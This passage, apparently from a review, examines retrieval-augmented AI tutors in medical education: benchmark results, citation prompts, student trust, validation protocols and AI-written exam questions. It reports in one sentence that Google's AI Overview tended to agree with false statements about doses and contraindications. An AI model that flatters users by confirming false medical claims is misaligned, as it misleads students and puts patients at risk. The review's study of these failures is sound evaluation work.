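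The weakest models gained most from retrieval. Llama gained partly because retrieval stopped its tendency to choose option A whatever the question. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* found a similar pattern in rheumatology, where small models benefited most consistently. But choosing a better model could matter more than adding retrieval. DeepSeek R1 without retrieval scored higher than GPT-4o with it.

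Both this study and the Yale evaluation tested GPT-4o, but one found a small gain and the other a small loss. The difference in corpus is a likely reason. Searching 123 cardiology documents to answer a cardiology question can go wrong in far fewer ways than searching PubMed and Wikipedia. Tarabanis and colleagues also had the models rewrite each question, which is close to one of the fixes that worked at Yale. However, the guidelines in their corpus dated from 2012 to 2024, and the older ones may well have contained superseded advice. Exam scores also don't measure whether the explanations were sound.

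The urology study reports a more impressive number on weaker evidence. Sriram, Maheswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Artificial Intelligence in Urology*, connected Llama 3 8B to urology textbooks, guidelines and articles. They compared its answers to 150 questions with those of four Llama models that had no retrieval. An LLM judge preferred the system with retrieval in what they report as an average of 88.5% of cases. (Their own four results, from 86.67% to 92.67%, average 89.0%.)

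The 88.5% is a rate of preference, not the share of answers that were correct or the reduction in hallucinations. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, smaller than both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter models whose answers it judged. Its instructions favoured short answers and told it not to assume that the RAG answer was always right, which suggests that it could identify the RAG answer. The system also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama more often than the 8-billion one. One would expect the reverse from a test of medical accuracy, but the result would make sense if the judge was marking down long and technical answers. Urologists reviewed 50 of the responses, but the paper gives no figures for their verdicts.

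Sriram and colleagues also asked their system about "Aadhises", a disease they had made up, and the system correctly replied that it was not a recognised condition. Many models without retrieval failed the same kind of test at Mount Sinai. However, one example can't show how often the system would answer correctly.

### Prompts that demand citations

Requiring a citation for every claim is a natural response to models whose answers disregard the retrieved passages or go beyond what they support. Pawlik and Deniziak tested this on 500 US licensing exam questions with six open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters. They compared four prompts: one without retrieval, a neutral one with retrieved textbook passages, a strict one that required a citation for every claim, and one that asked for a long chain of clinical reasoning.

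The neutral and strict prompts generally raised accuracy over the prompt without retrieval. The largest gain, 41.2 points for Gemma 2 27B, is so large that some of it may reflect formatting. A program read each answer from the exact words "Answer: [Letter]", so a correct answer in any other format would have scored nothing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strict prompt made no significant difference. The reasoning prompt lowered accuracy in every model, although step-by-step reasoning had reduced hallucinations in the larger models that Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested without this kind of retrieval.

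Pawlik and Deniziak also measured how many of the models' sentences the retrieved passages supported. Under the strict prompt, the checker still flagged 87–88% of sentences from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as unsupported. That figure overstates the problem because the checker compared strings of characters, so it could flag a faithful paraphrase or an ordinary step of reasoning. But some models, mainly Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, produced "phantom citations" or gave a correct answer from memory when the passages did not support it.

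The paper concludes that strict citation is the safest of the four prompts. This is reasonable because readers can at least check a cited claim, but the results don't show that the prompt made most sentences faithful to their sources. A model can follow the instruction by putting a citation number after each sentence, whether or not the source supports it. SourceCheckup found that GPT-4 with web search also cited sources that didn't always support its claims.

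An answer can even be right while its passages are useless. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026), in *RAG-X*, scored retrieval and generation separately, which gives four possible outcomes:

- The passages contain the answer and the model uses them.
- The passages contain the answer but the model fails to use them.
- The passages lack the answer, but the model's reply still appears to rest on them.
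- The passages lack the answer and the model does not lean on them.

The third outcome, which Sivakumar and colleagues call a hallucination or "lucky guess", made up 33.9% of responses. A student who reads such an answer may learn something true, but will also learn to trust a citation that doesn't support the answer.

One way to tighten the link between an answer and its source is to require word-for-word quotations, as *Verifiable by Construction* examines. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, which is much easier than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. Quotation would not help with the glia example, though, because the 2008 lecture does contain the sentence about ten glial cells.

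### Whether strong models still need retrieval

Much of the enthusiasm for medical RAG comes from results with older models. Med-RISE, described in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025), is a typical example. Its developers tested it between March and August 2024 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models. Med-RISE rewrote the question, searched a local database and a list of 200 approved websites, summarised the results and checked the facts in its answer before showing it. When the local and web results disagreed, it used the web result as the more recent one, a sensible guard against outdated passages.

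With Med-RISE, GPT-3.5's accuracy on four sets of 200 questions rose from 47.6% to 63.9%, and GPT-4's rose from 67.9% to 80.8%. Hallucination rates, as judged by two physicians, fell by 11.8 to 18.0 percentage points. These were real improvements at the time, but newer models have since matched them without retrieval. GPT-4 with Med-RISE scored 86.5% on the US licensing questions, while GPT-4o without retrieval scored 92.2% on questions from the same source in the Yale evaluation.

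Retrieval now adds little on exam questions of this kind. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four corpora. Retrieval usually changed scores by one or two points, and sometimes lowered them. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 86.4% on three multiple-choice sets without retrieval, 83.6% with passages from medical textbooks, and 86.5% with passages from Yahoo Answers, a website where anyone could answer a question.

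The model probably answered mostly from memory, with the passages as a minor distraction, since Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be a better guide to medicine than a textbook. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence. But their scores alone can't rule out that the searches returned poor passages from every corpus, and the Yale experts found many examples of both faults. The largest gains fit this second explanation, because they came when the models answered questions based on PubMed papers by searching PubMed, which contained the right passages.

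Many exam questions also require reasoning that even a perfectly relevant passage may not supply. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found no benefit from retrieval in a small model, and notes that a licensing question usually requires the candidate to combine several findings.

These models were all much weaker than the best of late 2026. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, Google, November 2026) provides the most recent evidence on stronger ones. The team turned 436 articles from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, into thousands of patient scenarios. Gemini models wrote a plan for each patient, and an LLM judge compared the plans with the reference work. The team had calibrated the judge against physicians' ratings.

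Web search raised the share of acceptable plans by an average of only 0.8 points. The gain was larger for guidance that had recently changed (4.6 points) and for the international versions of guidance that differs between countries (4.2 points). These are Google's results for its own models and search engine, but the pattern is plausible. A model has already learned the standard treatment of a common disease, but is less likely to have learned what changed last month or what doctors do outside the US.

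Models were still much less accurate on these questions when they had to search for the right guideline than when they were given it. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* shows a similar gap in smaller models. Ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 50.29% to 56.57% on 350 questions, while other experiments that supplied hand-picked or known-correct passages reached more than 80%, so finding the right passage seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

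Giving a model only the relevant passages can work better than giving it the whole document. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that condensed excerpts consistently worked better than full articles. Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care. The model answered 35% correctly with no document, 54% when given the whole document and 71% when given only the retrieved passages.

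Retrieval also helps with rare cases, even for a strong model. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published reports of patients whom standard guidelines did not cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to 82% with retrieved case reports. That is close to a best case, because the corpus contained the reports the questions came from. The models still made a significant number of errors even when given the correct report.

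Local policy is a similar case. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found that the best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only about 80% on two tests of Brazil's official clinical guidelines. A model trained further on text based on those guidelines scored 86.3% on one of the tests. Further training can therefore supply local knowledge without retrieval, but repeating it after every revision of the guidelines would be laborious. Google's AI Overview, which answers from web results, tended to agree with any statement it received, including false ones about doses and contraindications. It may therefore confirm a student's half-remembered dose, and provide a link, even if the dose is wrong.

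Retrieval can make answers more accurate but less complete. In *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026), a system that worked from eye-care guidelines scored 0.66 for accuracy on hard questions, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.4. For completeness, it scored 0.05, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5.4. The overall scores were nearly equal. A more accurate answer is less useful to a student if it leaves out the part they needed.

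Comparisons between finished products are less informative because the products differ in much more than retrieval. OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, scored 81.3% in the cardiology study, about the same as GPT-4o without retrieval. Yet in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), it was rated well above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for accuracy and quality of sources. That analysis was restricted to OpenEvidence users, who may be inclined to like the answers of a tool they have already chosen.

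None of these studies tested students, but they suggest which of a student's questions most need retrieval. A strong model can probably explain how loop diuretics work without retrieval, and a poor search might make the explanation worse. Retrieval is much more useful for questions about this year's hypertension thresholds or the antibiotic policy of the hospital where the student is on placement. It is most useful for course content, such as which classification of seizures the lecturer will examine, because the model may not have been trained on the lectures. Someone still has to remove outdated lectures from the folder the system searches.

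## Retrieval-based tutors in medical courses

Some medical schools have given students chatbots that answer from course material. Studies of these tutors have looked at how much students used them, how far students trusted them, how accurate the answers were and whether students learned more. A good result on one outcome is weak evidence of a good result on the others, since students can trust a tutor that is often wrong or learn nothing from an accurate one.

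### NeuroBot TA at Dartmouth

Thomas Thesen teaches a neuroscience and neurology course at Dartmouth's medical school in the US. He and Soo Hwan Park, a former student on the course, built NeuroBot TA, a chatbot that retrieves passages from the course's textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines. They designed it to answer a question only if these documents support an answer. In 2025 they reported in *npj Digital Medicine* on 190 students who took the course in autumn 2023 or autumn 2024.

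The students did not use it much. *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning* (Thesen, 2026), a conference presentation that seems to cover the same 190 students, reports 360 conversations containing 2,946 messages, or fewer than two conversations per student over the whole course and about eight messages per conversation. The US students who kept diaries for Brody and colleagues used AI tools much more heavily, so the Dartmouth students may well have done most of their chatbot work elsewhere.

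Use rose sharply before exams, and much of it was outside working hours, when staff were hard to reach. Students mostly asked the chatbot to clarify basic content or answer questions about course logistics. According to Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows*, they used it mainly to check facts and seldom for long discussions.

Dartmouth also reports that students "overwhelmingly" trusted NeuroBot TA more than general chatbots, but its figures don't show an overwhelming majority. Of the 143 students who completed the final survey, more than a quarter mentioned trust and reliability, and nearly half thought the chatbot was a useful study aid. The students commented in their own words, so those who didn't mention trust may still have trusted the tool.

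The main complaint was that NeuroBot TA couldn't answer questions beyond the course material, which suggests that the restriction worked some of the time. But a student who gets no answer may turn to a general chatbot, whose reply won't be based on the course material. Thesen recommends adding documents about course logistics, introducing the tutor early in the curriculum and telling students clearly what it does not cover.

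Neither account reports how often NeuroBot TA was wrong, or whether students who used it did better in the exam.

### Smaller studies of students' opinions

Students using NotebookLM, a Google tool, choose and upload the documents themselves. For *Medical Students’ Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman (2026) encouraged 284 second-year students at the University of Bristol to use it between March and June 2025. They supplied six protocols for carrying out clinical examinations and written guidance on the tool.

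Only nine students provided data, two in a joint interview and seven in a survey. One had never used NotebookLM and two had used it rarely, so six had much experience with it.

Both interviewed students trusted NotebookLM more than an ordinary chatbot, mainly because they could see and control its sources. One said it does "in a sense solve that problem of hallucinations". Survey respondents were less enthusiastic. Four rated the information somewhat or very reliable and three were neutral, though two of those three had hardly used the tool. Another respondent worried that the information was unreliable but still found NotebookLM useful for writing practice questions on examination findings.

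Control over the sources keeps out bad documents, but the model can still misread a protocol or add a step from its training.

The nine students made up 3.2% of the year group, and students who volunteer for a study of an AI tool probably like AI more than other students do. Two of the researchers also taught them, which may have discouraged criticism. The interviews help explain why a student might trust NotebookLM, but they can't show how common that trust is.

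Sisu Athwala, a tool at the University of Peradeniya in Sri Lanka, advises students on exam technique, study habits and stress. In *Artificial intelligence based personalized student feedback system*, Seneviratne, Manathunga and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 Turbo to a set of instructions from experts in medical education. Students first fill in a form about their study methods, stress, strengths and weaknesses. The system condenses the form into a query, finds the advice that best matches it and begins a conversation. For the problem of studying to exhaustion, it suggested working for 25 to 30 minutes at a time with five-minute breaks.

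Fifteen student counsellors read the feedback. All agreed that it covered a student's strengths before areas for improvement, and 70–90% agreed with other statements, for example that it gave clear plans and personal advice. Of the 25 students who gave their views, 92% found the advice on stress helpful, 60% the study techniques and 52% the advice on exam performance. The exam advice may have scored lowest because the system relied on the form and never saw a student's exam papers. Students asked for feedback on their papers, and two also wanted to talk to their lecturers.

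Seneviratne and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of 1.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, but this was measured on summaries of 1,000 news documents, so it is not an error rate for Sisu Athwala. The counsellors judged whether the feedback was good advice, which does not show whether a tutor states medical facts correctly.

### How accurate the answers were

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from tests of the tools alone. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (2025) describes a comparison by Arun and colleagues in which Anatbuddy, a retrieval-based anatomy chatbot, had significantly higher factual accuracy than ChatGPT-3.5. *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* (2025) cites the same comparison but calls the gains modest and dependent on context. The comparison also used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of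 date.

*Retrieval augmented generation in dentistry* reports a test of NotebookLM on 46 two-choice questions about a form of damage to tooth roots. NotebookLM, working from selected literature, got 96% right, compared with 89% for Google's Gemini. This three-question difference could easily be due to chance.

Students can also use services that search the medical literature. The best known is probably OpenEvidence, which was built for doctors. In the diaries that Brody and colleagues collected in spring 2025, only 7% of students used it, while 9% used NotebookLM and 89% used ChatGPT. Most of those students had not yet started clinical training. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* reports that 38.8% of its 49 respondents, 13 of whom were resident doctors, used OpenEvidence. In *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, 23 of 39 residents used OpenEvidence daily or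 weekly, and only three used ChatGPT that often. These samples are small, but they suggest that trainees turn to OpenEvidence as they begin to see patients.

Studies disagree about how accurate OpenEvidence is. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence invented citations. But real citations don't guarantee right answers. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for the heart's tricuspid valve, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 6.14, so the true advantage could be very small. The more recent *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* favoured OpenEvidence over newer general models. Because the studies used different questions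 and models, their results don't settle which tool a student should prefer.

A lecturer can list every document that a course tutor searches, whereas OpenEvidence's choice of sources is harder to inspect. According to the review *OpenEvidence*, the company's founder, Daniel Nadler, says the model has trained only on material the company may freely use, including US government sources and journals it has licensed. *OpenEvidence: Enhancing Medical Student Clinical Rotations With AI but With Limitations*, a paper on student placements, objects that users can't tell why the service picks one source over another. Repeating a question can also bring back different sources.

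### Whether students learned more

The best evidence on learning comes from *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (2026), a small trial at the University of South Carolina. Roark, Choi and colleagues built two customised versions of ChatGPT, one for a case of Cushing disease and one for a case of prostate cancer. Each drew on material the teachers supplied and asked students to explain their reasoning instead of simply giving them answers.

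Forty-four second-year students prepared for one case with the chatbot and for the other with their usual resources. A random draw decided which case they used the chatbot for. They filled in a form about their preparation and then discussed the case in a small group. The teachers who marked the forms and discussions did not know how any student had prepared.

| Outcome | With the chatbot | Usual preparation | P value |
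|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation form, out of 12 | 10.3 | 9.4 | <0.001 |
| Group discussion, out of 16 | 14.9 | 13.7 | <0.001 |
| Quiz 2–4 days later, out of 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| End-of-block exam questions, out of 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.052 |

The chatbot clearly helped students prepare for the discussion. Its effect on what they remembered is uncertain because two questions per case are too few to detect a modest difference. The result for the form needs some caution because the chatbot led students through the case in stages that matched the form's structure. Longer study may also explain part of the benefit, since 16 of the 26 students who commented said that the chatbot took more time than usual.

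Roark and colleagues did not formally test the chatbot's accuracy. They suggest that it may be less prone to error than a general chatbot because it used course material, but the trial had no group assigned to a general chatbot. The trial instead compared the course-based chatbot with students' usual preparation, and 38% of the students surveyed after that preparation had used general AI tools for it.

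In *Enhancing self-directed learning with custom GPT AI facilitation among medical students* (2024), 103 students took a problem-based course with or without a customised ChatGPT called LearnGuide. After 12 weeks, the LearnGuide group scored about seven points higher on a standard test of critical thinking. The other group had no AI support, so an ordinary chatbot might have helped just as much. Outside medicine, *Interact More, Learn More?* compared a retrieval-based tutor with conventional teaching in an introductory marketing course and found no significant difference in interest, confidence or academic performance.

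At King's College London, 20 first-year students revised anatomy both with Lenny AI, a chatbot, and with textbooks and web searches. Lenny AI ran on GPT-4o with detailed instructions but no retrieval. The students rated it higher than their usual resources for clarity and quality, but *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* found no significant gain in their test scores. With 20 students and ten scored questions per topic, the trial could have missed a real gain, but it shows that students can rate a chatbot highly without a measured benefit.

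| Source | Tool | Use | Trust | Accuracy | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth and Thesen | NeuroBot TA | Logged | Survey comments | Not reported | Not reported |
| Athavale and colleagues | NotebookLM | Self-reported | Interview and ratings | Not measured | Not measured |
| Seneviratne and colleagues | Sisu Athwala | Not reported | Ratings of usefulness only | Ratings of advice, no fact check | Not measured |
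| Roark and colleagues | Two custom chatbots | Not logged | Student comments | Not formally tested | Teachers' marks and test questions |
| *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* | Lenny AI, no retrieval | Supervised sessions | Survey and focus groups | Informal check beforehand | Test questions |

None of these studies compared a retrieval-based tutor with an ordinary chatbot on what students learned or how many errors they absorbed. The gap extends beyond medicine. *From automation to augmentation* notes that recent pilots of such tutors in higher education report favourable opinions but don't link students' use of the tutor to their assessment results.

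Roark and colleagues propose a three-group trial comparing traditional preparation, a general chatbot and a course-based chatbot. To count the errors students absorb, the researchers would also have to record each tool's false statements and later test students on those points without the tool. Veeva's *Physician response evaluation with contextual insights vs standard engines* describes a registered trial with part of this design. The plan is to randomly assign about 56 resident and senior doctors to OpenEvidence or ChatGPT and have them solve real cases. The trial will measure how well doctors work with each tool, not what they remember afterwards.

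### Whether trust reduces checking

Students who trust a tutor more may check it less, and automation bias gives some reason to expect this. Less checking is not always harmful, though. If a tutor gives e wrong answers and the student checks a share c of its answers, catching every error in those, the number of wrong answers the student believes is on average

e × (1 − c).

A retrieval-based tutor that makes fewer errors than an ordinary chatbot can still leave students worse off if they stop checking its answers. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and a student checks half of the answers, and so believes five wrong ones. If the tutor gets four wrong, the student who stops checking believes four. If it gets six wrong, the student believes six, which is one more than before. These numbers are invented. Real ones are not yet available because the studies of tutors did not count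 how often students checked answers or how many errors they missed.

The Bristol interviews are a little reassuring, because the student who said that NotebookLM in a sense solved hallucinations also described comparing answers with a textbook and lecture slides. But this is one student's account of their own habits, given to two of their teachers.

Comparing an answer with lecture slides is also a weaker check when the tutor has drawn on those slides, because it can't reveal an error in the slides themselves. The Dartmouth students used NeuroBot TA mainly to check facts, and students who rely on a tutor to check everything else have less reason to check its answers.

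Visible citations may raise trust. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* scored four tools on a scale where their scores add up to roughly zero. OpenEvidence scored 24.7 for accuracy in the analysis of text alone and 35.7 in the one that included citations. The citations may have helped the experts confirm that the answers were right, or just made the answers look better. Students have less knowledge to help them tell whether a cited answer is right or just looks better.

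Dartmouth reports that Thesen's team is exploring a next version of NeuroBot TA that would answer a wider range of questions and mark answers based on course material as highly reliable. The label would help students see which answers are based on the lectures, but it would also appear on answers that misrepresented a lecture or repeated an outdated one. Students who know the subject least would be the most likely to believe those answers.

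## Validating AI tools and AI-written teaching material before use

Students who trust an AI tutor may not check its answers, so the school that provides it has good reason to check them first. A validation protocol is a fixed procedure for testing an AI tool or AI-written material before students use it. It gives teachers an estimate of how many errors remain and how serious they are, though it won't catch every error.

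### A protocol, step by step

The steps below draw on two reviews. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) collected studies of ways to reduce hallucinations. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looked at how researchers test medical systems that use retrieval. (This is a different Zhao from the one who counted invented references.) Neither review tested these steps together, and Zhao, Miao and colleagues warn that nobody has validated their list of recommended checks.

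Suppose a medical school wants to give second-year students a chatbot that answers questions about heart drugs from the course's lecture notes.

1. Write down who will use the tool, what for, and which errors would do the most harm. Here, students will use it alone at home. Teachers might call an error severe if it could hurt a patient (ACE inhibitors are safe in pregnancy), moderate if it gets an important fact wrong (the mechanism of a common drug) and minor if it concerns a detail (the year of a trial).
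2. Write test questions like the ones students ask. Give each a reference answer before anyone sees the tool's reply, listing the points a correct reply must contain, the source and any alternative that a current guideline supports. Keep the questions from the developers, who might otherwise tune the tool to pass them.
3. Add questions with a false premise, such as "Why does furosemide raise potassium?" (it lowers it). Also add questions that the lecture notes can't answer, for which the right reply is that the notes don't cover the subject. Report these results separately, because students ask such questions less often than the test does.
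4. Have two experts grade every answer independently by severity, and a third settle their disagreements. If the tool uses retrieval, they should also check whether it found relevant passages, so that they can tell a failed search from a misread passage.
5. Calculate how far the two experts agreed before they discussed their grades. If agreement is poor, rewrite the definitions and grade again.
6. Compare the results with a release threshold chosen before the test, for example no severe errors in 300 answers and moderate errors in fewer than 3%.
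7. Repeat the test after every change of model, instructions or corpus. Record which version students are using, log the errors they report, and decide in advance how many errors will lead the school to withdraw the tool.

A school could borrow an existing scale for the severity levels. Basu and Huynh describe the MediHall Score, which gives 1 for a correct statement, 0.6 for a wrong attribute such as size or location, 0.3 for the wrong type of disease, and 0 for an invented or omitted disease. But averaging these scores hides differences in severity, because two invented diseases in 100 statements give the same mean (0.98) as five wrong sizes. Counting the errors at each level avoids this.

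The third step can also include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a tool fail. Basu and Huynh cite an exercise by Chang and colleagues in which 20.1% of ChatGPT's medical responses were inappropriate. About half of these, or roughly one response in ten, were hallucinations. Indirect questions in an assertive tone were especially likely to produce them, and a student who is sure of a half-remembered fact may well ask this way. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, though, because the testers were looking for failures.

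Retesting can easily miss a small change in accuracy. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, two retrieval systems answered the same 250 questions, and clinicians rated the two systems differently on only five. The same system did better on all five, but if the systems were equally accurate, one of them would do better on all five by chance about 6% of the time. With 250 questions, a school that replaces its model could therefore detect a large loss of accuracy, but not a loss of one or two percentage points. It should still read every answer that changed, since one new severe error matters even if the overall difference is not significant.

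### What agreement between experts shows

Suppose two experts each grade the same 100 answers as acceptable or severely wrong, with these invented results:

| | Expert B: acceptable | Expert B: severely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| Expert A: severely wrong | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, which sounds impressive. But each expert called 90% of answers acceptable, so they would often have agreed even if they had graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

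κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa reflects the experts' agreement on severe errors, which matter most to the school, better than the 90% raw agreement does, because they agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called severely wrong.

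In the postoperative study, three clinicians who did not know which system had produced each answer agreed closely across 750 answers (kappa 0.854). Annotators in Kim and colleagues' study agreed far less on the type of hallucination and on clinical risk. Judging whether an answer is accurate is probably easier than classifying its errors or rating their danger, so a school that grades by severity should expect to spend time on definitions and practice cases.

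To measure agreement between markers who use a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. In *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, DeepSeek-V3 and two experts marked the same 20 student-written patient records. The ICC was 0.893 between the AI and the experts' average mark and 0.791 between the two experts.

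This doesn't show that the AI was the better marker. An average of two experts' scores varies less than either expert's scores alone, so it is easier to agree with. The estimate of the experts' agreement with each other was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.511 to 0.911 from 20 records.

Agreement between graders also can't show that they are right. Two doctors who learned the same outdated threshold will both mark a wrong answer as correct.

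### How many items to check

The numbers in this part and the next are illustrations. If each item has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a set of n items contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each AI-written question has a 1% chance of containing an error, a bank of 200 questions has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing at least one. A school that wants a bank with no errors has to check every question, because checking a sample can only estimate the error rate.

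If experts check 100 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. This 3% is the 95% upper confidence bound. When a sample of n answers contains no errors, the bound is approximately 3/n, unless the sample is very small.

| Items checked, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the true error rate |
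|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a class asks the chatbot 2,000 questions in a term, an error rate of 3% means 60 wrong answers. This is why the example threshold for severe errors required 300 answers without one. Even 300 may be too few for a tool that many students will use for years.

The figures in the table hold only if the experts notice every error. If they miss 20% of errors, finding none in 100 answers is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 3.7%.

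### When two layers of checking miss the same errors

Checking in layers seems to solve the problem of imperfect reviewers. Suppose 10% of AI-written items are wrong, reviewers miss 20% of the wrong ones, and students miss 45% of those that remain. (The 45% lies between the rates for Waldock's students and Zhou's trainees.) The share of items that are wrong and get past everyone is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

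This holds only if the two groups miss errors independently, meaning that students are no more likely to miss an error that reviewers missed than any other error. That is unlikely, because the plausible errors that reviewers miss are also hard for students to spot, whereas both groups easily notice a drug name from the wrong class.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are wrong, and half the errors are plausible and half are obvious. The percentages below keep the reviewers' overall rate at 20%, and would keep the students' overall rate at 45% if the students saw all 100 errors.

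| Type of error | Wrong items | Reviewers miss | Students then miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 50 | 18 (36%) | 14.4 (80%) |
| Obvious | 50 | 2 (4%) | 0.2 (10%) |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 14.6 |

Nearly 15 wrong items in 1,000 now get past both the reviewers and the students, instead of nine. The reviewers removed most of the obvious errors, so students mainly see plausible ones, which they are worst at spotting. In the worst case, students would miss all 20 wrong items that the reviewers missed.

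### AI-written examination questions

In *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations* (2023), Klang, Portugez and colleagues had GPT-4 write a 210-question exam modelled on an existing one. Five specialists in internal medicine, surgery, gynaecology, psychiatry and paediatrics reviewed the questions without knowing that an AI had written them. They judged one question (0.5%) to have a completely wrong answer, and about 15% needed revision.

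The 0.5% counts only the one false question, so it understates the exam's risk. Another 13 questions had more than one defensible answer, usually because the case left out necessary information. A student who picks a defensible answer that isn't in the key loses the mark and may learn that a correct idea is wrong. In total, 14 of the 210 questions (6.7%) had an unreliable answer.

Some of the other faults were obvious. One question described a 38-year-old woman as postmenopausal, and another offered ectopic pregnancy as a possible cause of a man's abdominal pain. There were also repeated questions, outdated terms and two questions that asked which option was *not* true, a format the specialists consider poor. Up to 30% of the surgery questions had problems, compared with 20% in gynaecology, 10% in paediatrics and internal medicine, and none in psychiatry. The paper gives no measure of agreement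 between reviewers, so it is hard to know whether GPT-4 was worse at surgery or the surgeon was stricter.

One of the corrections was wrong. GPT-4 had written a question about a woman with a painful, swollen leg and a clot in the "superficial femoral vein", with anticoagulants as the answer. Klang and colleagues classed this as a mistake because doctors treat superficial clots with anti-inflammatory drugs, and they rewrote the question to make an anti-inflammatory the right answer. Despite its name, the superficial femoral vein is a deep vein, and a clot there requires anticoagulants, as Dhaliwal (2009) explains in *"Superficial" Report Leads to "Deep" Problem*. GPT-4's answer was right, and the correction would have taught students to undertreat a dangerous clot. This may be the one question that the specialists counted as false, which was also in surgery, but Klang and colleagues do not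 say so.

The mistake is common. Dhaliwal describes a young woman whose emergency doctors read the same term on an ultrasound report and sent her home without anticoagulants. One of them noticed the error two days later. When researchers presented such a case to clinicians in 1995, only 24% recommended anticoagulants.

A second reviewer from the same group would therefore have helped little. If each has a 76% chance of getting this question wrong, both will be wrong about 58% of the time. By comparison, if reviewers missed 20% of errors whatever the question, two would both miss an error only 4% of the time. A vascular surgeon would be a better second reviewer, since Dhaliwal notes that vascular specialists don't make this mistake. Reviewers can also look up the answer instead of relying on memory, especially before they overrule the answer they are checking.

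Other studies mostly report that AI-written material is about as good as teachers' own. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (Hallquist, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Cheung and colleagues compared 50 questions from ChatGPT with 50 from two professors. Five assessors found no significant difference in overall quality, though they rated ChatGPT's questions lower for relevance. In another study covered by the review, Yanagita and colleagues had GPT-4 write summaries of 184 diseases for teaching. Three physicians rated 56.0% of them sufficient, 28.3% acceptable with gaps and 15.8% deficient. Too many were deficient for teachers to hand the summaries out unchecked, even if editing them takes less time than writing them from scratch.

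### Accurate questions can still be too easy

A factually correct question may still test students poorly. Two further measures, difficulty and discrimination, can be calculated only from students' answers. Difficulty is the share of students who get the question right, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination is the correlation between success on that question and the score on the rest of the test. It is high when strong students tend to get the question right and weak ones don't, and zero when everyone gets it right.

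*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at the University of Bonn in which a neurophysiology teacher and GPT-4o each wrote 20 questions on the same topics. In June 2025, 145 second-year students answered all 40 in a practice exam.

| Measure | Teacher's questions | GPT-4o's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of correct answers | 48% | 77% |
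| Mean discrimination | 0.30 | 0.29 |

An expert checked GPT-4o's 20 questions beforehand and found them all accurate, but a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

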